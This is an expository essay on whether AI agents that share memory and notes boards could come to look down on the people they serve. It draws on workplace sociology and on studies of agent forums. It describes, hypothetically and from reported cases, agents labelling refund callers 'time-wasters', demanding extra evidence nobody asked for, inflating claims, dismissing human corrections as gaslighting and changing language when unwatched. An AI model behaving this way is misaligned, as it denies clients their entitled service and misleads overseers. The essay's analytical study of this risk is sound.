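# Whether peer communities among AI agents could erode their regard for the people they serve

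## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

People who do the same job often come to share a view of the people they serve, and it is frequently unflattering. They form it by talking to one another where their patients, passengers or customers can't hear. AI systems now do a good deal of service work too. Some keep notes from one day to the next, and some read what other AI systems have written. AI systems that exchange messages might likewise come to hold the people they serve in lower esteem, or at least talk and act as though they did.

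In a hypothetical online shop, forty customer-service agents answer the phone, look up orders and pay refunds. An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps on someone's behalf. The shop is their *principal*, the person or organisation whose instructions and interests an agent should serve. The callers are their *clients*, the people who receive the service.

By default, a model retains no information from one call to the next. The shop has therefore given its agents *persistent memory*, meaning notes, files or summaries that an agent writes in one session and that it or another agent reads in a later one. This memory includes a shared notes board. Most of the notes are routine and useful, such as that the courier in Leeds is running two days late or that the discount code for kettles has expired. One afternoon, after several long calls, an agent writes on the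 board that callers who ask for refunds are "time-wasters", and the other thirty-nine agents read the note the next morning before their first call.

Maybe nothing comes of it, or maybe a few of the agents repeat the phrase in their own notes, and a week later they are asking refund callers for a second photograph of the broken kettle, which the shop never told them to do. That would be *drift*, a gradual change in an agent's attitudes or conduct after deployment that nobody intended. (If the shop had ordered its agents to make refunds harder, the callers would be no better off, but the change would be a policy rather than drift.) If the agents also start correcting any colleague who writes kindly about refund callers, they have a *norm*, a shared expectation about how to act or speak that members of a group enforce on one another. Sociologists call the attitudes, labels and rules of conduct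 shared by people in the same line of work an *occupational subculture*.

The notes board is a *shared forum*, meaning any place where agents can write messages that other agents read, whether or not anyone intended that use. A comment field in the order database would also qualify. Engineers can create such forums without planning to. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how the consultancy Thoughtworks assigned ten engineers to build an airline's operations system with AI agents, and how they accidentally rediscovered something about coordinating the agents. In older AI research, a blackboard is a workspace that several programs read from and write to.

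A sour remark in a group chat could outlast the conversation if an agent saves it to memory. The AI Village, a long-running public project in which 27 agents built on different companies' models share a group chat, shows how this might happen. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, each agent begins a session with a prompt that contains its goal, the recent chat and its own memory file. After 40 actions it decides what to add to the file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. This process tends to preserve conclusions and lose doubts. For example, "Three callers today wanted money back for goods they had plainly used" could shrink, after a few rounds, to "refund callers are mostly time-wasters".

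Claims can also become more exaggerated over time. The Village agents once built a web tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent them a polite and probably automated refusal. The agents filed this as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of their campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. But the same agents also wrote onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned that none of them went back to, so a line on a board may go unread. Kozobarich observed a single project with no control group, which is enough to show that such things happen but provides little evidence of how often.

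### Front stage and backstage

The usual terms for talk of this kind come from the sociologist Erving Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), which treats everyday encounters as performances in which people try to control the impression they make. The front stage is where they perform, such as a hotel dining room. The backstage is where they can stop performing, such as the hotel kitchen, and expect no one from the audience to walk in.

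*Backstage talk* is what workers say to one another where clients cannot hear. Goffman observed that teams "very regularly derogate the audience" once it has gone. In a Shetland hotel kitchen, the staff gave guests belittling code names, imitated their way of speaking and pulled faces at their requests. The guests were just as rude about the staff among themselves, though both groups were pleasant face to face. Performers sometimes praised an absent audience too, but Goffman thought derogation was much more common because it binds the team together and may make up for the self-respect that people lose when they have to be deferential all day.

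The forty agents are closer to what Goffman called colleagues than to what he called a team, because they never face the same caller together. Colleagues put on the same routine for the same kind of audience at different times and places. They get to know each other's difficulties and come to speak the same social language, and their words for the audience tend to mark it as a group of outsiders. The notes board might have this effect on the agents. Goffman's explanation may not apply to them, though, because it depends on lost self-respect, and it's doubtful that an agent has any to lose on a long call. If agents do disparage their callers, one possible reason is the *persona*, the character a model takes on in response to its instructions and context. A board full of shift notes resembles a staff room, so a model writing there might take on the character of a weary clerk.

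Goffman explicitly declined to say that secret backstage talk was any more real than polite talk, and the same people do both, so it would be a mistake to assume that the backstage reveals the truth. A place is also backstage only relative to some audience. The callers never see the notes board, but the shop's engineers can read all of it, and the agents may have information showing this.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) describes an experiment based directly on Goffman's distinction. Some prompts told language-model agents that someone was monitoring them, and others told them they were isolated. The agents' language differed systematically between the two conditions. When the experimenters reworded the description of the unwatched setting, the output fell between the two, which suggests that part of the effect depends on phrasing. The experiment doesn't show that models become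 contemptuous when they are told no one is watching.

In writing about AI agents, the "principal" is the party the agent works for. This can be confused with Goffman's later use of the term. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) explains, in a discussion of AI in the workplace, that he used it for the person whose position an utterance establishes, as opposed to whoever composes it or speaks it aloud.

### What low regard consists of

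*Regard* is how an agent or worker speaks of clients and principals, weighs their interests and treats them. A researcher can measure any one of these without learning much about the others. For example, a clerk may call customers idiots over lunch and then spend an hour sorting out a stranger's lost parcel.

Speech is the easiest to study because agents leave a large written record of it. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) collected sentences about humans from Moltbook, a public forum where AI agents post and people can only observe. A language model then classified whether each sentence made a sweeping judgment about humans, on what dimension, and whether the judgment was favourable. Of 5,248 judgments about morality, friendliness, competence or autonomy, 68.5% were about competence, and more than three quarters of those were negative. These figures measure what agents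 write. The posts don't show how well an agent serves people, and an agent that posts about slow, forgetful humans may be doing excellent work for one of them.

An unwelcome remark on a notes board isn't always a sign of low regard. "Three claims this week used the same photograph of a cracked screen" is a warning about particular claims, and a colleague can check it. "Time-wasters" applies to everyone who asks for a refund and gives the next agent nothing to check. "Refund callers usually haven't read the returns page" is harder to classify, because it might be both true and a bit sour.

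How much weight an agent gives to clients' interests in its reasoning is harder to measure. If the agent writes its reasoning down, one can check whether it mentions that the caller has gone four days without a working fridge, or only that the call is running long. But written reasoning may leave out things that affected the decision. A better test is to give the agent the same case several times and change what is at stake for the caller, say from a £5 mug to a £500 fridge, while keeping the shop's cost of looking into it the same. If the agent takes no more trouble over the fridge, it probably isn't giving the caller's interests much weight, however courteous its wording.

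Treatment covers whether the caller gets the money, how long it takes, how many documents the agent demands, and whether the agent explains the right of appeal. Suppose the forty agents paid 90 of every 100 valid claims before the "time-wasters" note went up. If they still pay 90 a month later, the board has become ruder but the callers have lost no money. If they pay 75, another 15 of every 100 callers with valid claims go unpaid, and it hardly matters to them whether the agents were rude on the board. Even then, the note might not be the cause. The shop could have tightened its rules that month, or the new claims could have been harder to verify. Showing that the note caused the drop would require comparing agents that had read it with agents that hadn't, on the same claims and under the same rules.

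### Whom the low regard is aimed at

The "time-wasters" line is about users, the people on the phone. An agent could just as easily write that the shop's managers don't understand their own refund policy, or that courier drivers lie about failed deliveries. These remarks sound similar but pose quite different risks.

If agents think little of callers, the callers lose money, and they can't easily notice because each of them sees only one call. Only someone with the records can see a pattern across thousands of calls, and that is usually the shop, which saves money on every refund it doesn't pay.

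Low regard for the operator, the company that runs the agents, is a control problem. An agent that no longer trusts its managers' judgment may bend their rules or take their corrections less seriously. For example, it might pay refunds it shouldn't out of sympathy for callers. Such an agent can have too little regard for its operator and plenty for its users, and a single score for "attitude to humans" would not show the difference.

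Third parties have the least protection. A driver could lose shifts because forty agents have decided that drivers lie, but the driver has no account with the shop and may never find out that the agents wrote anything.

When an agent works as a personal assistant, its user is both client and principal, so if it dismisses what the user wants, it is also dismissing its instructions.

Existing counts don't always keep these groups apart. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) sampled 1,500 random Moltbook posts and found 37 that passed judgment on someone absent. About eight of these (22%) concerned the posting agent's own human, a category that covered operators, creators, users and owners, and included praise. Xu and colleagues looked at remarks about humans in general, and they point out that humans appear on such a forum as users, supervisors and onlookers at once. A complaint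 that humans are slow could be about any of these, or about nobody in particular.

### Which deployments have the ingredients

For the refund story to happen in practice, agents need to serve clients, have lasting memory and be able to read each other's notes. By December 2026, commercial products support all three, though not always together.

Customer-service agents are ordinary commercial software. In June, Salesforce (2026) agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, a company whose agent resolves customers' queries from start to finish by chat, email, text message and phone. The closest thing to the notes board came in December, when Dotson (2026), in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, reported that the firm's new Agent Memory captures information from exchanges between agents, employees and customers. For example, if a customer tells a sales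 agent that their company plans to expand into Europe, a marketing agent can later use that information. One can easily imagine an agent sharing a remark such as "this one always wants a refund" in the same way.

Teams of agents that work for the same group of people also have shared memory. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes a system, launched in beta in August, that builds on an earlier Tencent project. The earlier project summarizes who each user is and how they work, based on many conversations. Kerner worried that a factual error in the shared context would affect everyone on the team. An unfair entry about a person would reach just as many readers and be harder to spot, since there may be no fact to check it against.

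Personal agents have memory but don't necessarily have peers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents dots as assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and learn what matters to the user. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Meta sells a rival called Muse. These assistants are starting to connect with company records. Salesforce (2026), announcing a joint product with OpenAI, said dots can work around the clock with live customer information and flag important conversations for sales staff. Personal agents may also contact companies on a customer's behalf. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices a $300 price cut on a television its user has just bought and starts a refund request once the user approves. The "time-waster" on the phone to the forty agents could therefore be another agent, acting for a person who is waiting for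 the money.

Agents on public forums have peers but do little of the work of serving people. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) describes Moltbook as a common space where thousands of agents with different owners, models and instructions post without central coordination. Their posts have many readers, but no one comes to them there for help.

### Four views of what would follow

People who have thought about agents in this position could reasonably expect very different things. Some expectations concern where the talk comes from and others what it leads to, so more than one could be right.

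One view is that agents could come to look down on their clients through much the same process as human workers do.

Another view is that such talk does little harm, because people who complain to coworkers about customers often still serve them well.

A more skeptical view is that agents' complaints about humans are role play. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* quotes a description of the models as "pattern-matching their way through trained social media behaviors".

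The last view is that loyalty to peers is the greater danger, because agents who don't look down on anyone may still side with each other against a human. This happened in the AI Village, where agents had spent a day looking for a document. When people told them it did not exist, the agents took the correction for gaslighting.

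## The view that agents could come to look down on clients as workers do

Few people join the police or study medicine because they look down on the public. Improving Police's *The Subculture of Policing* reports that Peter Nickeas, a journalist who interviewed scores of Chicago police officers over six years, found that most had come to the job wanting to help people. If people who started out well disposed later develop contempt, something about their work or their colleagues probably causes it. An agent that starts out courteous might be exposed to the same influences.

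Sociologists have studied how this happens mainly through participant observation. As Becker (1958) explained in *Problems of Inference and Proof in Participant Observation*, the researcher joins a group's daily life, watches what situations its members run into and how they behave, and talks to them about it. Bacon, Loftus and Rowe (2020) point out in *Ethnography and the evocative world of policing (part I)* that the method can expose gaps between what people say and do. It's much worse at showing how common an attitude is. Most of the classic studies cover one workplace or a handful, and nearly all are more than forty years old.

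### Clients who get in the way

Howard Becker did one of the earliest of these studies while working as a pianist. In 1948 he was a graduate student in sociology who also played six nights a week in a bar on West 63rd Street in Chicago. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Who's the deviant here?*, he recalled realizing that if he wrote down what happened there, he would have field notes.

Becker's 1951 article on dance musicians and their audience describes players who saw themselves as artists with a gift that other people lacked. They respected jazz played the way musicians wanted to play it, but the people who paid for the evening usually wanted something else, and a band that ignored them might lose the job. The musicians called these people "squares" and thought they were wrong about practically everything, not just music. They avoided squares when they could and liked to have a barrier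 between themselves and the dance floor. Becker thought workers in any service trade were liable to this resentment, because they meet their clients in person and the clients try to tell them how to do the work.

Medical students were in a very different position, since a hospital patient could hardly fire them, but they still developed an insulting word for some of their clients. Becker (1993), in *How I Learned What a Crock Was*, describes joining a group of third-year students at the University of Kansas Medical School in the fall of 1955, as part of the study later published as *Boys in White* (1961). In his first week, the group visited a talkative woman with all sorts of aches and pains, and on the way out a student called her a "crock".

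Becker asked what "crock" meant. The student fumbled, then said it was someone with a psychosomatic illness. The next patient had a gastric ulcer, which the physician used as an example of psychosomatic disease, so Becker called the patient a crock. The students told him the man wasn't one, because he really had an ulcer. After more questions and more patients, Becker and the students defined a crock as a patient with many complaints and no physical disease that anyone could find.

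He still didn't know why the students minded crocks. He started from the idea that when people draw insulting distinctions among those they regularly deal with, the distinctions reveal what they want from the relationship. So he asked the students what crocks kept them from getting. They said they couldn't learn anything from a crock. They wanted to hear a real heart murmur through a stethoscope, and a patient who merely feared a heart attack had no murmur to hear. Their teachers pointed out that an ordinary practice would be full of such patients, which ought to have made crocks excellent training. But the only treatment anyone taught was to talk to them, and the students felt they had learned that from the first one.

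Crocks also took a long time to examine, and students had little time. They were so careful with it that a student who had already seen three heart attacks might trade patients with another who had seen three diabetics. The students also hoped to cure people, and they couldn't cure a crock, who in their view had never been sick.

A crock was a patient who took up a student's time and gave little in return, even if the patient hadn't behaved badly. The word could also carry older prejudices, since in the medical stereotype crocks were overwhelmingly women.

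Becker's idea can also help explain agents' complaints, such as calling refund callers "time-wasters." If the online shop grades its forty agents on how many calls they finish in an hour, refund callers do hurt their scores, and the label makes sense in the way "crock" did. If nobody limits or measures the length of calls, an agent loses nothing by a long one, and the phrase more likely came from human complaints in the model's training text.

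### Labels that decide who gets what

A word like "crock" affects clients when workers use it to decide how to treat them. John Van Maanen described how police officers did this in his 1978 essay "The Asshole". He had trained alongside recruits in a large American police department and then ridden with officers on patrol. He found that the officers sorted citizens into three types. "Suspicious persons" were people who might have committed a serious offence. "Assholes" were people who didn't accept the officers' view of the situation. Everyone else was a "know-nothing", an ordinary citizen who couldn't understand police work.

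In one exchange in the essay, a driver stopped for speeding asks why the officer isn't out looking for real criminals. The officer replies that he is picking on the driver for being an asshole, which he hadn't known until the driver spoke. Van Maanen divided encounters like this into an affront, a clarification and a remedy. The affront is the challenge to the officer's authority. During the clarification, the officer decides on a remedy by working out whether the person knew what he was doing and whether he could have acted differently. Officers believed that someone who knew better and had a choice deserved punishment, which might be a tongue-lashing, an arrest or a beating. Someone who had a choice but didn't know better needed teaching. Officers might ignore or isolate people who had no choice.

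What the driver said changed the officer's opinion of him, and with it the treatment he could expect, even though his speeding offense was the same. Van Maanen also worried that this process would reinforce itself. In a passage that Improving Police quotes, he predicted that officers who saw the public as foes would probably magnify whatever cues supported the stereotype, so that more encounters would end in improper arrests or attacks. He was making a forecast about policing and had not measured this effect.

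Hospital staff had less freedom to punish people, but they still found ways. For his 1979 article "Normal Rubbish", Roger Jeffery observed casualty departments (emergency rooms) in one English city and interviewed their doctors. The doctors liked patients who let them practise skills they needed for their exams or their chosen specialty. "Rubbish" meant people with trivial complaints, drunks, tramps and people who had taken overdoses. The staff thought these patients had broken the rules of being ill because they had brought it on themselves, weren't really unwell, didn't want to get better or wouldn't cooperate. The staff couldn't refuse to treat them, so they were hostile and kept them waiting longer.

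One might suppose that the rubbish was a small minority. In a thesis on emergency staff, Joudrey found that most patients violated the staff's idea of what the department was for, which was quick repair and quick release of serious cases of recent onset. The workers were comparing people with a kind of patient who didn't turn up very often. (Some of Joudrey's results also conflicted with earlier studies of emergency departments, so one shouldn't assume that every casualty ward works like Jeffery's.)

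The refund callers could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the agents' instructions describe an ideal caller who has read the returns page, kept the box and photographed the damage. Most people with a broken kettle will have done at most one of these things. An agent that compares them with the ideal caller will judge that nearly all of them fall short, and it could do so without the wounded authority that Van Maanen saw in the police.

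### Why the first reply matters

One student's opinion of a patient becomes a shared label only if other people accept it. The best evidence on how that happens comes from a school cafeteria.

The sociologist Donna Eder and her colleagues spent three years in the early 1980s listening to lunch-table talk among 11 groups of students at a Midwestern middle school, according to Education Week's *Busybodies Benefit From Trading Scuttlebutt* (1989). They hadn't planned to study gossip, but they heard so much that they could hardly avoid it. Eder and Janet Enke analysed recordings of it in their 1991 article "The Structure of Gossip". Once someone had named a target and passed judgment, the others tended to support the judgment, expand on it, explain it, exaggerate their feelings about it, ask for clarification or challenge it, according to Xu's *What Did You Say She Was Like?* (2018).

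Baker's *Gossip & popularity*, citing Eder, summarises research on middle-school gossip in which about 80% of replies were encouraging. The order of replies made a great difference. Other students rarely disagreed after an encouraging reply, but they were more likely to disagree if someone countered the remark straight away.

One of the recorded conversations shows how strong the pull was. It appears in a New York Times article by John Tierney, which stephen (2009) shared with a mailing list in *staffroom gossip*. A group of eighth-grade girls were calling an overweight classmate a cow, and one of them, Julie, had to ask whom they meant. Two replies later, she had recognized who it was and agreed that the classmate was a cow.

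Timing plausibly matters because the second person to speak has to contradict only one friend, while the fifth may have to contradict four. But Eder and Enke observed these conversations and didn't assign anyone to object, so part of the pattern may have another cause. Perhaps most early challenges came when the target had friends at the table, who would have objected anyway.

A made-up calculation shows how much the order of replies could matter on the agents' notes board. Suppose each of an agent's thirty-nine colleagues, deciding independently, has a one-in-five chance of objecting to "time-wasters." The chance that nobody objects is about one in 6,000. Now suppose they reply in turn, and if the first agrees, each later agent's chance of objecting falls to one in fifty. The chance that nobody objects is then about 37%, even though the agents started with the same opinions.

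A notes board works differently from conversation at a lunch table. Most agents may read the note without replying, and an objection posted three hours later can still be the first reply. But an agent that later summarizes the board might keep the label and drop the objection.

Also, the pupils were talking about other children rather than clients. A later study, *Gossip at Work* (Hallett, Harger and Eder, 2009), comes closer to the workplace by analysing videotapes of teachers' formal meetings at an elementary school. Tim Hallett spent a year taking field notes and interviewing staff, then taped 13 meetings of about 40 minutes each, according to Indiana Daily Student's *IU study shows gossip can be both weapon, gift* (2009). The main target of the gossip was the new head of the school, who was the teachers' boss rather than a client.

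The teachers were more careful than the pupils, because a colleague might report them. They used sarcasm, or praised the previous head for having left them alone to teach. They were also better at steering the talk. When a meeting began to blame the assistant head for a boy who had shaped his hair into horns, an ally of hers asked for the boy's name, which turned the conversation to his odd behaviour. The ally then raised a different problem that was the head's fault, and so protected her friend without openly disagreeing with anyone. Hallett and colleagues identified eleven kinds of reply that earlier models of gossip had missed, four of them indirect and seven that avoided or redirected the talk.

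The shop's engineers can read the notes board, so it may resemble one of these meetings more than a cafeteria. If so, agents might word the label more politely, perhaps as "another customer who found the returns page challenging". A colleague could counter it by asking which order the note was about.

Agreement doesn't make a label accurate. In an earlier experiment that Xu reanalysed, a student got to know a stranger and then described that person to someone else. The speaker and the listener ended up with fairly similar impressions, but the listener's impression matched the stranger's self-description poorly. Xu coded 114 of these conversations and found signs that listeners who offered their own judgments agreed more with the speaker but were no more accurate. Few of the correlations were statistically significant, so this is weak evidence at most.

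But people generally believe the gossip they hear. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* followed 309 Dutch adults for ten days and collected 5,284 instances of gossip. Those who heard it overwhelmingly thought it was true and changed their opinion of the target. When their opinion improved, they were more inclined to help that person and less inclined to avoid them. These were only intentions, though, and many people complain about clients and still serve them perfectly well.

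### Too many clients and too little time

Michael Lipsky's 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* offers a reason why such different workers end up with such similar habits. Lipsky, a political scientist, wrote about public employees who deal with citizens directly and have considerable say over what each citizen gets. He drew on research about schools, police forces, welfare offices and courts rather than studying a single site himself.

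These workers have too many clients and too little time, money and information. Extra staff may not help for long, because demand tends to grow when the service improves. The workers therefore can't do the job as officially described, so they ration their help. They keep people waiting, don't mention services that people might ask for, and concentrate on the clients most likely to succeed. They also come to think that the clients they can't help don't deserve help or wouldn't benefit from it.

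On this account, the shortage comes first, and workers' low opinion of clients makes it easier to live with. If that's right, courtesy training won't achieve much while the caseload stays the same. Lipsky's explanation fits Jeffery's doctors and Becker's overworked students quite well, but it fits the dance musicians badly, since they had all evening and only one audience, and despised it because of what it wanted to hear. So scarcity is probably a common cause of contempt, but not the only one.

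### What agents have in common with these workers

Workers on the bandstand, on the wards and in the patrol car had four things in common. They kept having the same trouble with clients, they had colleagues who had it too, they could talk where clients couldn't hear, and they had some choice about how to treat clients.

Thousands of people call customer-service agents about the same few problems, but a worker experiences trouble as recurring only if they remember it. A medical student was tired of his fourth "crock" because he remembered the first three. Without the persistent memory the shop gave them, the agents would experience every refund caller as their first.

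The student had met the patients he complained about, and could recall one who turned out to be pleasant, or really ill. An agent that reads the board each morning may "know" about hundreds of refund callers without having spoken to any of them, so it has no experience of its own to set against the label. This makes the analogy stronger in one respect. It is weaker in another, because the shop can delete the note overnight, while a hospital could not make its students forget the word "crock".

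The agents have plenty of peers with the same trouble. All forty may even be copies of the same model, with the same instructions and inclinations, which could help or hurt the callers. If the model tends to correct unfair generalisations, any copy that reads the note might object, but if it tends to go along with them, there may be no copy that objects.

Callers can't see the board, which gives agents the kind of privacy that Goffman's hotel staff and other workers have used to be rude about the people they serve. *Othering in gossip* (Jaworski and Coupland, 2005) mentions recordings in which a woman who worked in a shop expressed contempt for awkward customers whom she had to treat with respect. Foster, in *Research on Gossip*, cites evidence that judgments passed through a network tend not to reach the person they concern, who then has no chance to correct them. A refund caller can't explain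 that she rang three times because the line kept dropping if she doesn't know that the agents consider her a time-waster for calling so often.

Private talk isn't necessarily mostly contemptuous, though. Foster also reports research in which people eavesdropped on public conversations and found that critical remarks about absent people took up less than 5% of the time. Another study found that negative gossip took up about 14% of the time in coffee-break conversations at work.

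Agents' discretion varies a lot between deployments. If the order system automatically pays every claim under £20, the agents may have no say over the refund itself. They could still make it harder to get, because they could decide how many questions to ask, how long to keep looking for a missing order and whether to mention the right of appeal. Jeffery's doctors likewise had to treat everyone but still punished patients, mostly by making them wait.

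### What agents lack

Both the medical students and the casualty doctors judged patients partly by what they could learn from them, and agents have no careers to advance in this way. But the human cases seem to require only that workers want something from the encounter that clients often fail to provide. A refund agent could meet that condition because its training and instructions give it objectives, such as a target of six minutes per call, and a client can get in the way of those.

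The analogy is also easiest to resist here. If an agent's only aim is to help the caller, a long and confusing call is part of its work rather than an obstacle to it. The Kansas students were on the ward to learn as well as to treat people, and crocks hindered their learning. To look down on callers for a similar reason, an agent would need an aim that competes with their interests. Companies often supply such aims by asking for shorter calls or fewer refunds, but they can withdraw them more easily than Becker's musicians could have given up wanting to play jazz.

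Agents don't get tired in the way people do, either, though at least one experiment has tried overworking them to see whether their attitudes change. But Lipsky's rationing doesn't depend on tiredness. An agent that may take only twenty steps on each case, or must clear a queue of 300 by evening, has to do less for someone, and labelling clients gives it a quick way to choose whom. Agents may not need the comfort that a human worker gets from thinking that the neglected clients didn't deserve any better. An agent that doesn't feel guilty doesn't need that excuse, so it could ration its effort without forming a low opinion of anyone.

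Police officers care so much about controlling an encounter partly because they could be physically hurt, and a caller can't physically hurt an AI agent handling refunds. Van Maanen's account of affront and remedy is therefore probably the least useful of these studies for predicting what agents will do. But the general mechanism doesn't depend on danger, since the musicians and medical students weren't in any.

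Status is harder to set aside because it plays some part in all the workplaces. Musicians saw themselves as artists, doctors as healers and officers as people who deserved obedience, and in each case some clients didn't treat them that way or gave them no chance to live up to that image. Nobody has shown that an agent has a comparable self-image to protect, though it might write as if it did when imitating a weary clerk. The first "time-wasters" note would then come from imitation rather than a grievance.

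The later steps could still happen without those conditions. An agent that reads the note the next morning can't tell whether annoyance or imitation produced it, because the words are the same either way. So the missing conditions are mostly a reason to doubt that agents would invent contemptuous labels on their own. They are a weaker reason to doubt that agents would pick up a label already on the board, whether another agent or a human supervisor wrote it.

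### The refund callers, step by step

In the online shop, the process might begin when the managers set a sensible-looking target of six minutes or less per call. Refund calls average eleven minutes, so refund callers keep the agents from meeting the target, as crocks kept the students from a free afternoon. If the managers had exempted refund calls, the process might well have gone no further.

An agent writes that refund callers are time-wasters. It would have been more accurate to write that refund calls take eleven minutes because the order system requires the same address twice. The next reader would then have looked for the problem in the software rather than in the customers.

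The first colleague to respond adds that half of them haven't read the returns page. Eder and Enke call this kind of reply an expansion, and it makes a later objection less likely. If a colleague had instead written that most of Monday's callers had kettles from a faulty batch, the others would have had a reason to doubt the label before anyone endorsed it.

By Wednesday some of the agents are asking refund callers for a second photograph. They don't refuse anyone, and the shop's rules don't forbid the request. Before the note, 90 of every 100 people with valid claims got their money. Now 15 more of every 100 give up because they have thrown the kettle away, can't work the upload page, or have to get back to work. The managers judge the agents by average call length, which has fallen, so the agents appear to be doing better.

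At the end of the week, an agent summarises the records and writes on the board that 15 of every 100 callers with apparently valid claims dropped them after being asked for more evidence. The figure is correct, but it will look like proof to the agents who read it on Monday that those callers were time-wasters.

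## How such attitudes spread among workers and outlast those who began them

Medical students graduate, so a word like "crock" would disappear from a hospital within a few years unless somebody taught it to the next class. New workers can pick up a low opinion of clients from older colleagues' stories, on-the-job training, written records and group chats. They can also form one on their own after a few bad weeks with the same sort of client, and it is hard to tell from most studies whether workers learned the attitude from others or formed it themselves.

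### What recruits learn from older officers

Police recruits' attitudes change quickly. Van Maanen (1972, published in a journal in 1975), in *Police Socialization*, gave questionnaires to all 136 recruits in four academy classes of a big-city American police department and repeated them in each of the next four months. The recruits spent twelve weeks at the academy and then six weeks on patrol with an experienced field training officer. When they arrived, they believed that working especially hard would win them approval from the department, their supervisors, their fellow officers and the public. That belief weakened sharply, and by the sixth month their attitudes to the job were close to those of patrolmen who had been there for two years.

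Their sergeants may have contributed to this. Recruits who were keen on their first day tended to get good ratings from the sergeants, but those who were still keen in their seventh month tended to get worse ones. The academy's ranking of the recruits had almost no correlation with the sergeants' ratings (0.02). One veteran advised newcomers to forget everything they had learned in the academy and take it easy.

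Van Maanen measured recruits' motivation, commitment and satisfaction, though, not their views of the public. His closest question was whether hard work would win the community's approval. The response rate also fell from 90% for the first questionnaire to 57% for the fifth, although recruits who stopped answering had held much the same attitudes as those who continued. So the study is good evidence that newcomers come to resemble their colleagues within months, but it provides little evidence about contempt for citizens.

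Much of the teaching takes the form of stories. In *Taking stock*, Paoline (2003) describes how a police recruit's education usually begins with senior officers' "war stories" and continues on the street with lessons in how things work in the real world. He also criticises the idea of a single police culture, since attitudes vary between departments, ranks and officers with different styles of policing. A recruit's education therefore depends a good deal on which officer they are paired with.

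For *Saying One Thing, Meaning Another*, Ford (2003) asked police recruits what they remembered of the stories they had heard in training. According to eCampusOntario's *Socialization of Police*, 85% of the stories were neutral about the law, and only 11% referred to illegal acts such as excessive force, unconstitutional searches or lying in court. Ford had expected many of them to encourage lawbreaking. The recruits may have forgotten some stories or misunderstood what the instructor meant by them.

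Those figures are less reassuring than they look, because a story can be neutral about the law and still be contemptuous of the public. A recruit could learn that drivers are fools from a story about one who talked himself into a ticket, even if the story involved no illegal act. But stories also carry a lot of practical knowledge. The College of Policing's *Socialisation of student officers* cites research in which experienced officers used war stories to teach newer ones how to do the job. The forty refund agents' notes board has the same mixture, with a note about the late courier in Leeds next to one about "time-wasters", so the shop would lose useful information if it wiped the board.

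For *Socialization of Police Violence*, Rizer (2025) rode with and interviewed officers in Los Angeles, Montgomery and Miami-Dade, and found that what field training officers taught often departed from official policy. One Los Angeles trainer told him that, as a trainee, he was posted behind a tree with a shotgun by his own trainer and told to shoot the suspect if the man ran at him. The trainee smiled at the prospect. His trainer approved, and seemed to like him more from then on.

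The former trainee was training recruits himself by the time he told Rizer this story, apparently with some glee. That makes at least two generations of trainers, and he was rewarded for showing the right attitude when he was the recruit. However, the subject is violence rather than contempt, and Rizer studied trainers and their leaders without following recruits to see which attitudes they kept. As he points out, his 54 respondents also can't represent American policing.

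### Whether training hardens medical students

Medicine has better data, which for a while seemed to show an alarming loss of empathy during training. Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues, in *The devil is in the third year* (2009), followed 456 students at Jefferson Medical College, who rated their own empathy on arrival and at the end of every year. Their scores hardly changed for two years, then fell at the end of the third, the year when students begin to spend most of their time with patients, and stayed down until graduation.

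Colliver, Conlee and colleagues (2010) re-examined eleven studies of this kind in *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated*. They objected mainly to the scoring. The Jefferson scale has twenty statements, each rated from 1 to 7, and researchers usually add up the ratings, so a small change on each statement looks large in the total. When Colliver and his co-authors converted the results back into average ratings, the typical decline from the first year of training to the last was 0.2 points, roughly what would result if one student in five rated every statement one point lower.

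Even that decline might not be real. In the studies that reported response rates by year, the rate dropped by about 26 percentage points between the start and end of training. If the more empathic students got bored of the form and stopped filling it in, the average would fall without anybody changing. The burnt-out students may instead have stopped answering, which would make the true decline larger than the measured one. Nobody can tell from the questionnaires which happened.

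Later work mostly supports the sceptics. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Empathy Changes In Medical Students* pooled 39 articles from 2009 to 2019 that used the student version of the Jefferson scale and found no significant change overall. American students' scores fell by 1.13 points on a scale from 20 to 140, and scores in other countries rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38. Spatoula, Panagopoulou and Montgomery found a moderate change across twelve studies with 4,906 participants, but it was significant only in studies that used the Jefferson scale. On other scales, where a real loss of empathy ought to show up too, the effect was about an eighth as large.

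Individual studies since then have had mixed results. Keshtkar, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education?*, found that clinical students at Leicester scored 1.82 points lower on empathy than students in the earlier years. *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?* followed 336 students from their second year to their fifth, and their average score rose from 112.8 to 115.6. Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues (2025), in *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training*, also reported a rise, at a Spanish school that had added workshops to each clinical rotation.

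Patients probably care more about how a student treats them than about any of these scores. *Revisiting the trajectory of medical students' empathy* (Andersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed thirty studies, fourteen of which reported lower empathy in later years. One of these studies, from 2010, compared second- and third-year students at an American school. The third-years rated their own empathy lower, but observers saw them show more of it in a practical examination. Perhaps they had come to judge themselves more harshly while getting better at talking to patients.

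It's also hard to use these studies as evidence that attitudes spread, because third-year students start meeting large numbers of patients at the same time as they start working beside tired junior doctors. If their empathy does fall, the cause could be the patients, the doctors or the hours, and a questionnaire given once a year can't separate these causes.

### Notes about patients the reader has never met

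An experiment on medical records can separate the effect of a colleague's words from the effect of the patient, because it changes only the words. In *Do Words Matter?* (2018), Anna Goddu and colleagues wrote two versions of a hospital chart note about a fictional 28-year-old man who came to the emergency department in severe pain caused by sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Both notes gave the medical facts needed to treat him, but one used neutral language and the other used the kind of language doctors sometimes use about patients they find tiresome.

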